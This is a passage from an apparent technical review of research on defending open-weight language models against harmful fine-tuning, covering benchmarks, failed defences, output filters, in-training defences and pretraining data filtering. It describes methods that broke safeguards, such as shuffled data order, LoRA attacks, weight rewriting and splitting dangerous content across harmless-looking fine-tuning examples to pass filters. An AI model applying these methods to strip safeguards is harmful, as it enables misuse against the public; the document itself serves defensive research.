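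### Seventy-two attacks on six defences

An experiment by Zloczower and colleagues shows how much the choice of standard matters. They built six defences into each of four open-weight chat models with seven or eight billion weights: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. Four were Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP and a SAM-based method from Fan and colleagues, which Zloczower's team adapted to suppress harmful answers instead of biosecurity knowledge. The fifth, VAA, trains the model to refuse while its weights are perturbed and concentrates on the examples the model handles worst. The sixth, SDD, trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text on unrelated subjects, so that later harmful training should damage its ability to follow instructions.

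The team then fine-tuned all 24 defended models on harmful answers at three learning rates (72 runs) and attacked the undefended models in the same way. Each run used three passes through the same data. At 21 points in each run, they measured the StrongREJECT score on 1,000 harmful requests kept out of the attack data, and general ability on 600 multiple-choice questions from four tests.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful after fine-tuning than at release. Its harmfulness score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases in individual runs ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate.

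| Model and defence | StrongREJECT score | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 with Vaccine | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| Zephyr with CTRAP | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| Qwen3 with VAA | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| Zephyr with VAA | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

Counting any rise in score as a failure gives a failure rate of 100%, but this is a poor standard. A score that starts near zero has almost no room to fall, and an increase of 0.022 on a 0-to-1 scale makes little practical difference. Zloczower and colleagues used a single random seed for each run, so we can't tell how much of a small rise is due to chance. An undefended model would also fail by this standard, so the count does not show whether a defence helped.

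The next table applies two stricter standards to the end of each run, which gives lower counts. The threshold of 0.1 is arbitrary. The 10% limit on lost ability comes from TamperBench, though Zloczower and colleagues measured ability with different questions.

| What counts as failure | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| Any rise in the StrongREJECT score | 72 of 72 |
| A rise of at least 0.1 | At most 69 of 72 |
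| A rise of at least 0.1, with at most 10% of ability lost | At most 67 of 72 |

The threshold of 0.1 excludes three runs, all with VAA on Zephyr. The limit on lost ability also excludes CTRAP on Zephyr, which lost 13% of its ability at the highest learning rate, and VAA on Qwen3, which lost 44%. These counts are upper limits, since other runs may also have lost too much ability. But an attacker can keep a version of the model from partway through a run. VAA on Qwen3 was more harmful partway through than at the end, and it may have had more of its ability left then.

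The defences helped least on Llama-3.1, where they made almost no difference to how harmful the model was after fine-tuning at the highest learning rate. The six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended with 0.528.

VAA on Zephyr is the clear exception, because its score stayed below 0.07 at every learning rate. But before any attack, the defended Zephyr averaged 42.5% on the ability questions, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one. Zloczower and colleagues note that three passes through one dataset is a limited attack, so they cannot say whether VAA would withstand a longer one.

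### Small changes that overturned published claims

RepNoise tries to strip harmful information out of a model's activations, which none of these six defences does. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had already tested RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeated the developers' own tests, with small changes, on the models the developers had released.

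RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers claimed that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues mostly used the kinds of attack that the developers said their defences could resist, and tested the version of TAR that restricts biosecurity knowledge. The table shows three of the changes.

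| Change to the test | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs with the attacker's data in random order | At two of three learning rates, the worst run was almost as harmful as the undefended model | In all three attacks, the most successful run restored more than 60% accuracy on WMDP-Bio |
| A standard public training program instead of the developers' own | About as vulnerable as the undefended model | Attacks became more consistent and generally more successful |
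| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 100 examples largely restored harmful answers | Text that TAR was supposed to preserve largely restored the restricted knowledge |

TAR's developers reported that two of the three attacks in the first row left accuracy at about the 25% expected from guessing, and the third raised it to about 45%. The undefended model scored about 70%. The published figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues found across their five runs. The developers' code always presented the attacker's data in the same order, so they saw only one outcome from a wide range.

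Shuffling the fine-tuning data does not make an attacker more powerful, because the examples, budget and method stay the same. But it did make the attack on TAR differ from those its developers had simulated, because the software fault described earlier had given the simulated and real attacks the same data order. This is good evidence for the coverage hypothesis. However, RepNoise's protection also varied from run to run, and RepNoise does not simulate fine-tuning, so a defence can be unstable for reasons other than coverage.

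A defence that holds in only some fine-tuning runs is easy to break, because an attacker with a copy of the weights can retry as often as they like. If it holds in 70% of runs, an attacker who tries five times with different random seeds has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of breaking it at least once.

RepNoise's developers had seen the same instability. An appendix to *Representation Noising* (2024) reports that the defence withstood three passes through the harmful data with one random seed but failed after a single pass at the same learning rate with another. The main results omit averages over seeds because the defence was so sensitive. The appendix also describes a stronger attack that raised the model's harmfulness score to 0.74 out of 1.

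Qi and colleagues found that TAR failed after seemingly trivial changes to the attack, such as a slightly different training schedule. They traced part of its apparent resistance to the first few steps of fine-tuning. In the attacks that TAR resisted, the gradients were extremely large at the start and the loss jumped, which probably damaged the model. When the researchers kept those steps stable, the loss fell smoothly and most of the knowledge returned, which showed that the earlier attacks had failed because of unstable training rather than missing information.

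The testers sometimes got past a defence without changing the weights. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio under the usual procedure, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. When the testers asked the same questions in the model's ordinary chat format and read the answer from its full response, accuracy rose above 45%. The developers' second version no longer had this weakness, but it became oversensitive to harmless questions about biology, lost ability on a wider range of tasks than the developers had tested, and answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model refused.

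Averaging results over many attacks can also hide a failure. TAR's main table gave an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which both TAR's developers and Qi and colleagues found could break the defence. If those two attacks restored accuracy to 70% and the other 26 left it at 28%, the average would be 31%, close to guessing, even though any attacker who chose LoRA would recover the full capability. The worst case is the better measure of protection against deliberate misuse. An average may be useful for judging whether ordinary users will accidentally undo a safeguard, if the mix of attacks resembles the fine-tuning they do.

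### Searching for the worst case

Qi and colleagues chose their variations by hand, while Hossain and colleagues automated the search in TamperBench. For each model and each attack, a program tried 40 configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful without reducing its accuracy on MMLU-Pro by more than 10%.

The nine attacks were fine-tuning on harmful data (with LoRA or on all the weights), fine-tuning on harmless data (by the same two methods), fine-tuning on harmful data in several languages, perturbing the model's embeddings, and three forms of jailbreak-tuning. Jailbreak-tuning combines a weight attack with a prompt attack by training the model on harmful examples whose requests also contain a jailbreak. One form of it produced the highest StrongREJECT score of any attack on 14 of the 21 models. Its average score across the models was 0.84, slightly above the 0.81 to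 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning.

The worst-case score was above 0.74 for every model, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with seven or eight billion weights. How safe these undefended models were originally made little difference to their final scores. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any attack, so it had few refusals for fine-tuning to remove, and it ended at 0.90. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had substantial safety training from its developer, ended at 0.88. This fits the prediction that robustness from ordinary safety training does not lower harmfulness after deliberate fine-tuning.

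Comparisons between pretrained and instruction-trained versions of the same models are less clear. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 under the malicious attacks, while its pretrained version averaged 0.84. In the Llama 3 family, instruction training made the attacked models more harmful, because they refused about as often as the pretrained versions but wrote better answers. Instruction training teaches models much besides refusing, so neither comparison isolates the effect of safety training.

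Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released with extra defences:

- representation rerouting;
- CRL, which extends representation rerouting with a training method that separates harmful from harmless activations;
- latent adversarial training;
- ReFAT, which simulates the removal of the refusal direction during training;
- TAR.

Representation rerouting and latent adversarial training, the two jailbreak-resistant defences, both failed to keep the worst-case score low. CRL ended at 0.87, almost the same as the undefended model. TAR did best, at about 0.76, which is 0.12 lower than the undefended model.

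TAR probably protects less than its advantage suggests. Before any attack, the TAR model answered 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues attribute eight percentage points of the drop to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. Since StrongREJECT also rates the quality of an answer, a model that knows less will tend to score lower even if it never refuses.

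TamperBench measures lost ability from the defended model's own starting point, so the limit on that loss also works differently for a damaged model. An attacked TAR model could stay within the limit with an accuracy of 16%, far below what an attacker would get from the undefended Llama. If the limit were measured from the undefended model's accuracy, the attack on TAR would count as a success only if fine-tuning had also restored the ability that the defence removed. The result also depends on the threshold for harm. All five defended models fail at a worst-case score of 0.74, but TAR would pass if the threshold were 0.80.

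Hossain and colleagues also trained defences themselves, applying seven methods to three models. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune left the average harm score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Targeted Vaccine and CTRL cut MMLU-Pro accuracy on the Llama models from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, about what guessing would give, yet the models' average harm scores were still at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

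Several of these defences were meant for weaker attackers, so the team repeated part of the test with a short attack that used very little harmful data. The team also tuned Booster and a version of TAR against this attack.

| Defence and model | Score after the weakened attack | After tuning the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Booster on Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster on Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

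The full-strength attack removed these gains, and every version of both defences, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82. Booster worked well on one model against the attack that the team had tuned it for, but failed against the larger attack. The coverage hypothesis predicts this, but so does the simpler explanation that stronger attacks are harder to defend against, because the full-strength attack was longer and used more harmful data.

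The worst-case figures are biased somewhat upward because each is the highest of up to 360 noisy scores, but the bias cannot explain results this far above the starting level. Most of the models had eight billion weights or fewer, but preliminary tests gave similar or higher scores on larger ones, including 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The benchmark covers only refusals.

### Measuring over a whole run

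A test that looks only at the end of an attack treats a defence that lasted 400 steps and one that lasted 50 as equal if both eventually collapse. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure resistance over the whole run instead. They tested eleven models every 100 steps during 500 steps of fine-tuning on biology data. Their score is

TRI = ∫ S(t) · A(t) dt,

where S(t) is one minus the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio at time t, and A(t) is its average accuracy on three tests of general ability. The run lasts from t = 0 to t = 1. Multiplying the two at each moment means that a model cannot earn a high score by being safe at one time and able at another.

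Suppose a model's ability stays at 0.6 and S falls from 0.75 (equivalent to guessing) to 0.30 when the defence collapses. If the collapse comes after 400 of the 500 steps, the score is 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.30), or about 0.40. If it comes after 50 steps, the score is about 0.21. A later collapse therefore gives a higher score on this measure, but not on a worst-case test such as TamperBench.

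| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (highest of the eleven) | 0.358 |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no added defence | 0.316 |
| Llama-3-8B with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama-3-8B with TAR (lowest of the eleven) | 0.145 |

Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that latent adversarial training outperforms the undefended baseline, but the gap is only 0.005. Changing one setting of the attack moved the score of Llama-3.1-8B by 0.022, and each ability figure comes from only 100 questions per test. The baseline is also a later Llama model than the one the defences started from. The ranking therefore can't show that either jailbreak-resistant model withstood fine-tuning better than an undefended one.

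TAR's result is more informative. Over the run, its accuracy on WMDP-Bio averaged about 8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model often must have failed to give a valid answer. Its general ability averaged only 14%. A test of safety alone would have ranked it as excellent. (The text of the paper gives TAR's score as 0.161, which would still put it last.)

A model that never knew much about biosecurity gets a high S without any defence. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, came first with no added protection, and Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its selected, partly synthetic training data might be the reason. The measure also disadvantages the model with representation rerouting, because its developers trained it to refuse harmful requests rather than to forget biology.

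Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that models' safety did not decline steadily during an attack, and some models recovered for a time. VAA on Qwen3 behaved similarly in Zloczower and colleagues' experiment. Evaluators who measure only at the end can therefore miss the most harmful version of the model, which an attacker can find by checking along the way.

### Claimed and measured resistance

Developers usually report that their defences resist more fine-tuning than outsiders find. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on open-weight models, reports that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning. When other researchers tested the defences, the best ones resisted only around several hundred steps.

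These figures use different units. Each fine-tuning step normally processes a batch of examples, so at 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take about 310 steps. A developer who claims 10,000 examples and a tester who measures several hundred steps could be describing the same amount of training. Hossain and colleagues cite the review but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than the review supports.

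Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed that their defence, TAR, withstood 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but Qi and colleagues restored most of the restricted knowledge with attacks of 1,000 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues later claimed hundreds of steps, which is roughly what the outside tests support. They still describe TAR as the first method to prove robust under the tests they ran, which is consistent with its failure under other tests.

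Some of the gap arises because developers tend to test against attacks that resemble the ones they trained against, and to run each attack only once. But outside testers can also underestimate a defence by setting it up badly. Hossain and colleagues first used the default settings from each original paper, and Booster did much better against the weakened attack after they tuned its settings. Bad setup can't explain the failures of models that developers trained and released themselves.

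Many developers of open-weight models publish no adversarial fine-tuning tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such tests before release.

### What a delay is worth

Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most current defences delay harmful fine-tuning rather than prevent it. In their experiment the delay was usually short. Harm in most defended runs rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

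Some defences aim at delay from the start, by making the harmful loss ill-conditioned, which means that it curves steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. Let κ be the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. If the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single minimum θ*, and the attacker uses a suitable fixed learning rate, then after t steps

‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t ‖θ₀ − θ*‖².

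The right-hand side falls to 1% of its starting value after about 460 steps when κ = 100 and about 46,000 steps when κ = 10,000. A developer who raises κ seems to get a proportionally longer delay.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that the formula gives only an upper limit on the distance left. A large κ does not guarantee a slow attack, because the attacker can still make rapid progress if the harmful gradient near the released weights is large. Their defence, BECON, therefore also trains the model towards a plateau, where that gradient is small. Their analysis still assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which language models do not have, so it does not guarantee that attacking one will take any particular number of steps. They report that BECON resisted harmful fine-tuning in their own experiments, but the developers of RepNoise and TAR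 reported the same of their defences.

A delay also has to be long enough to matter. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They think the difficulty of obtaining harmful training data might slow attackers more, but nobody knows by how much. Zloczower and colleagues cite an old rule from research on image classifiers that few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

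Qi and colleagues compare a limited but honest claim about a defence to the rating of a safe. One common rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes, which is useful if an alarm brings the police within that time. But nobody interrupts an attacker who has downloaded a model's weights, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

The attacker also needs to succeed only once, and sharing the resulting model divides the effort among everyone who uses it. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards are already available, so most people who want one need not run an attack themselves. Slowing fine-tuning also doesn't stop someone who uses another method. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports that attacks without any fine-tuning raised success rates on defended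 models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

A delay is more useful when the developer keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning as a service. The developer decides how long training lasts and can test the model before the customer uses it, so a defence that holds for a few hundred steps may last through all the training a customer is allowed. A defence can also help users who have no harmful intent. In TamperBench, CRL did nothing against malicious fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning on harmless data, the model defended with CRL had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

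## Safeguards that do not depend on trained refusals

Developers can limit misuse without training a model to refuse, but which methods work depends on who holds the weights.

### Who can change the weights

When a company hosts a model on its own servers, users choose the prompts but cannot change the weights, so they cannot exploit a lack of protection against weight changes. That weakness still matters to the company, because developers usually go on training a model after teaching it to refuse. Tulu 3 became easier to jailbreak during this later training. A company can catch such losses by repeating its safety tests after every training stage, and can add more safety training where needed.

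A company that sells fine-tuning gives its customers partial control of the weights. The company can limit the length of training, choose the loss function and learning rate, mix in its own data, and test the resulting model.

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up all of this control. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people download more than three million times a month.

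### Filters on prompts and answers

Many companies that host models also run separate classifiers that look for harmful text. Let c_in(x) be one classifier's estimate that the prompt x is harmful, and c_out(x, y) another's estimate for the answer y. The user sees the answer only if

c_in(x) < τ_in and c_out(x, y) < τ_out.

Lowering the thresholds τ blocks more harmful text and more harmless text. Neither estimate depends on θ, so the filters keep working even if later training damages the model's refusals. Some companies instead use classifiers that read the model's activations. These depend on θ, so a company may have to retrain them after changing the model.

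Like refusal training, filters are vulnerable to attackers who search for wording they do not recognise. An output filter can still catch an openly harmful answer to a disguised request. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, expect filters to reduce the success of prompt attacks considerably but not to stop them all. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, are more pessimistic and write that easily found jailbreaks still defeat filters.

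Filters protect a model only while its developer runs it. The developer can publish the filters along with the weights, which Casper and colleagues think is worthwhile, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out.

### Checking a customer's training data

A company that sells fine-tuning could also use a classifier to reject harmful examples in the customer's data. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that checking examples one at a time cannot reliably prevent misuse. They constructed attacks in which each training example, and each answer the fine-tuned model later gives, is harmless by itself, but the examples together contain the dangerous information. A filter that judges each of the model's answers separately has the same weakness, so a customer who can fine-tune a hosted model may also get around the filters that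 protect it from ordinary users.

### Defences during fine-tuning

The company also controls the training run. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested changes to the run that should keep a narrow set of bad examples from making a model misbehave in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples of each. They compared these defences:

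- **KL penalty.** The loss gains a term that grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from the original model's.
- **LDIFS.** The loss gains a similar term for the activations, measured at every fifth layer.
- **Persona vector.** The researchers find the direction in which activations shift when a system prompt asks for evil answers, and add it to the activations during training. The weights then have less reason to move that way, because the shift is already present. The researchers leave the vector out afterwards.
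- **Inoculation prompting.** During training only, the system prompt tells the model that it is evil and malicious.
- **Interleaving.** The company adds 5% of ordinary, harmless instruction data to the customer's examples.
- **Interleaving++.** The company adds the same amount but selects the examples that best separate aligned from misaligned models.

To select those examples, Kaczér and colleagues score each one by

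s = (L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε),

where L_al is the loss of an aligned model on the example, L_mis is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant. A high score means that the misaligned models find the answer much less likely than the aligned one does. Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, which made the model's other answers less coherent, so the team removed them. The method therefore works without any refusal training.

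Each defence must still let the customer teach the model something new. The team tested this with arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings, questions in Faroese, and school mathematics taught by reinforcement learning. They also counted it against a defence if it stopped the model from learning the customer's narrow task, even though the task in these datasets was to give bad answers. In the table, the first two columns are averaged over the four harmful datasets, and the arithmetic column over three versions of the task.

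| Defence | Misaligned answers, unrelated questions | Misaligned answers, trained subject | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese | Mathematics (reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0% | 66.3% |
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% | 39.5% | Not tested |
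| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| Interleaving | 2.2% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% | 40.3% | Not tested |

LDIFS had no effect. The KL penalty worked, but it discourages every departure from the original model, and the model learned none of the swapped arithmetic. The persona vector was the most effective defence in supervised fine-tuning. Under reinforcement learning, however, it left the model worse at mathematics than before training, and a weaker version left it no better, possibly because the model has to learn from its own answers, which it writes with the harmful direction active. Inoculation prompting worked much better on a model with 32 billion weights than on this one.

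Kaczér and colleagues recommend Interleaving++, which did not visibly impair ordinary learning, though they did not test this version under reinforcement learning. It also worked on insecure code, which the selection of added examples had not covered. The team chose those examples with models misaligned on legal, medical and security advice, and the misalignment rate on insecure code still fell from 4.0% to 0.3%. Besides the extra 5% of training, the method needs one scoring pass over the pool of examples for each model used.

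Most of the figures come from single runs, and a small language model judged the answers. Interleaving++ also left the narrow harm in place by design. After fine-tuning on the medical data, 52% of the model's answers to medical questions were misaligned, with or without Interleaving++. Kaczér and colleagues did not test data made to pass a company's checks, like Davies and colleagues' data. They also cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a model protected by a KL penalty became misaligned after a little further training without the penalty. For all these defences to work, a company must therefore control every step of training.

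### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

A developer who publishes the weights has to finish protecting the model before release. O'Brien and colleagues tried to do this by removing text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data, so that the model would have no such knowledge for an attacker to recover.

Their filter has two stages. The first searched every document for technical terms, which a language model had listed from 24,453 biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected for their work on unlearning. About 91% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed. In the second stage, a small classifier classified the remaining documents to decide which to remove. The whole process took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

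O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The strongest filter removed every document flagged by a word search, 8.4% of the main pretraining data, without using a classifier. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and reasoning, but much worse on questions from WMDP-Bio, which test knowledge of dangerous biology.

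The researchers found that WMDP-Bio overstates models' knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, far above chance. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and on this version the filtered models scored no better than chance.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the same biology papers. The filtered models resisted this better than models protected by representation rerouting, with or without latent adversarial training, and by their estimate the improvement was more than tenfold. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid representation rerouting but did not change the filtered models' scores. Filtering can therefore also remain effective after the harmless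 fine-tuning that ordinary users do.

Filtering lasted longer than TAR had in outside tests, though on different models and with different attacks. By the coverage hypothesis, it should have failed as RepNoise did, because it never simulates a change to the weights. But the hypothesis is about safety training, which changes how a model uses its knowledge without removing it, while filtering leaves less knowledge for a weight change to bring back.

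### Why ignorance lasts longer than refusal

Suppose an attacker needs a thousand separate facts from a model. A model trained to refuse already contains all of them, and a single tendency to refuse blocks access to the whole set. Fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to remove that tendency from GPT-3.5 Turbo, because training a model to comply on one topic also makes it comply on others. If the facts were filtered out of the model's training data, the attacker has to supply them, and training the model on one fact usually does not teach it the next. The attacker then needs text that covers most of the thousand.

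Like Casper and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues think that data is a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computation, since their own 10,000 training steps took only 17 hours on two graphics processors. WMDP's developers spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, which are only a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. An attacker who already has a good collection of dangerous material may also gain less from the model.

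Filtering a model's training data does not protect against information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a biology paper at hand. Models trained on filtered data answered well when the prompt contained the abstract. Models with representation rerouting mostly did not, so the two methods complement each other. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

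The argument about separate facts does not apply to dispositions such as deception. Models learn about lying from novels, news reports and court records, and removing that text would also remove much of what they learn about people. Lying requires no rare technical knowledge. Fine-tuning only has to make such behaviour more likely, as training on a few thousand lines of insecure code does in emergent misalignment.

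The available evidence on dispositions concerns toxicity and compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune than models trained on unfiltered data. Earlier studies found that such models were sometimes less resistant to jailbreaks, perhaps because a model has to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents but fails for general tendencies. The results of *Alignment Pretraining* fit this view, since filtering out text about AI did not keep its models aligned after harmful fine-tuning.

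Casper and colleagues note that nobody knows how well filtering training data works for abilities closely tied to useful ones, such as attacking and defending computer systems. They also cite evidence that models can infer facts from scattered pieces of text, each of which might pass a filter.

### Later tests of filtering

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing harmless requests more often. Refusal training therefore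 still works on a topic the model knows little about, at least when the model only has to separate familiar from unfamiliar text.

Their fine-tuning results are weaker for document filtering, the kind of filter O'Brien and colleagues used. At 1.8 billion weights, the attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical ability after token removal as after the unlearning method RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The advantage over RMU grew with model size. However, larger models also needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining computation, so the defence may become relatively easier to undo as models grow.

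*DETER* (2026) adds a second step, training the model during pretraining to predict the unwanted text badly. This made medical knowledge harder to restore, and it worked best when combined with filtering. The largest model tested had about a billion weights, and the paper does not claim the result holds for dangerous knowledge.

An attacker who has the data filtered out of a model's pretraining can reverse the effect of the filtering by fine-tuning the model on it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering out viral data lowered a model's rank correlation with laboratory measurements on viruses by 0.116. After fine-tuning on the withheld data, the filtered model did at least as well as the unfiltered one.

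Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether missing information explains the resistance. For example, a model with two weights, a and b, might output a·b·x. If its weights are (0, 1) or (0, 0), the output is always zero, so neither version contains any information about the task. Suppose an attacker trains each version to output x. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 takes (0, 1) to (1, 1), which gives the correct output. The weights (0, 0) never move, because both gradients are zero. How quickly a model learns therefore depends on more than the information it starts with.

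Someone can also rewrite a large model's weights so that every output stays the same but fine-tuning takes a different path. Rosati and colleagues did this to the models from *Deep Ignorance*, then fine-tuned them on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
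| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model's weights removed its advantage on the training questions and more than half of its advantage on new ones. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights made it look as resistant as the filtered one. The rewriting takes one pass over part of the weights, so an attacker could easily do it.

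Rosati and colleagues conclude at one point that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance, but three short runs of each attack cannot support a claim that strong. Their attack was also much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. On new questions, the rewritten filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one, though this gap is close to the variation between runs. Elsewhere they claim only that a developer cannot certify slow recovery by showing that the information is absent. Their results do show that comparing defences requires tuning the attacks to each model. Rathi and Radford partly did this, choosing the best learning rate for each model.

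### Fine-tuning a model for harm before release

A developer can also attack its own model before publishing the weights, and release the model only if the attacked version is not too dangerous. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading developer that had reported doing so.

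The team assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computation but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to train the model to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another on 264 computer-security puzzles.

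The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, and was generally the most capable of the open-weight models in the comparison, often by a small margin. The security version barely improved, because the original model had never refused these tasks and its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools. Without hints, it solved none of the simulated network attacks.

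OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" level in biology or cybersecurity. A model at that level could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm.

The amount of text a filter removes may also matter. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology sources. The model's biology scores were still in line with those of o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without this reduction. Halving the data leaves a model many chances to learn the same facts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document.

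Wallace and colleagues note that their result may understate the worst case, because their training data was small and they did not restore the filtered documents through further pretraining. Their comparison with other open-weight models has the opposite bias, because they did not fine-tune those models for harm. They also warn against judging each release only by what it adds to the models already available, because small increases over a series of releases could together reach a dangerous level.
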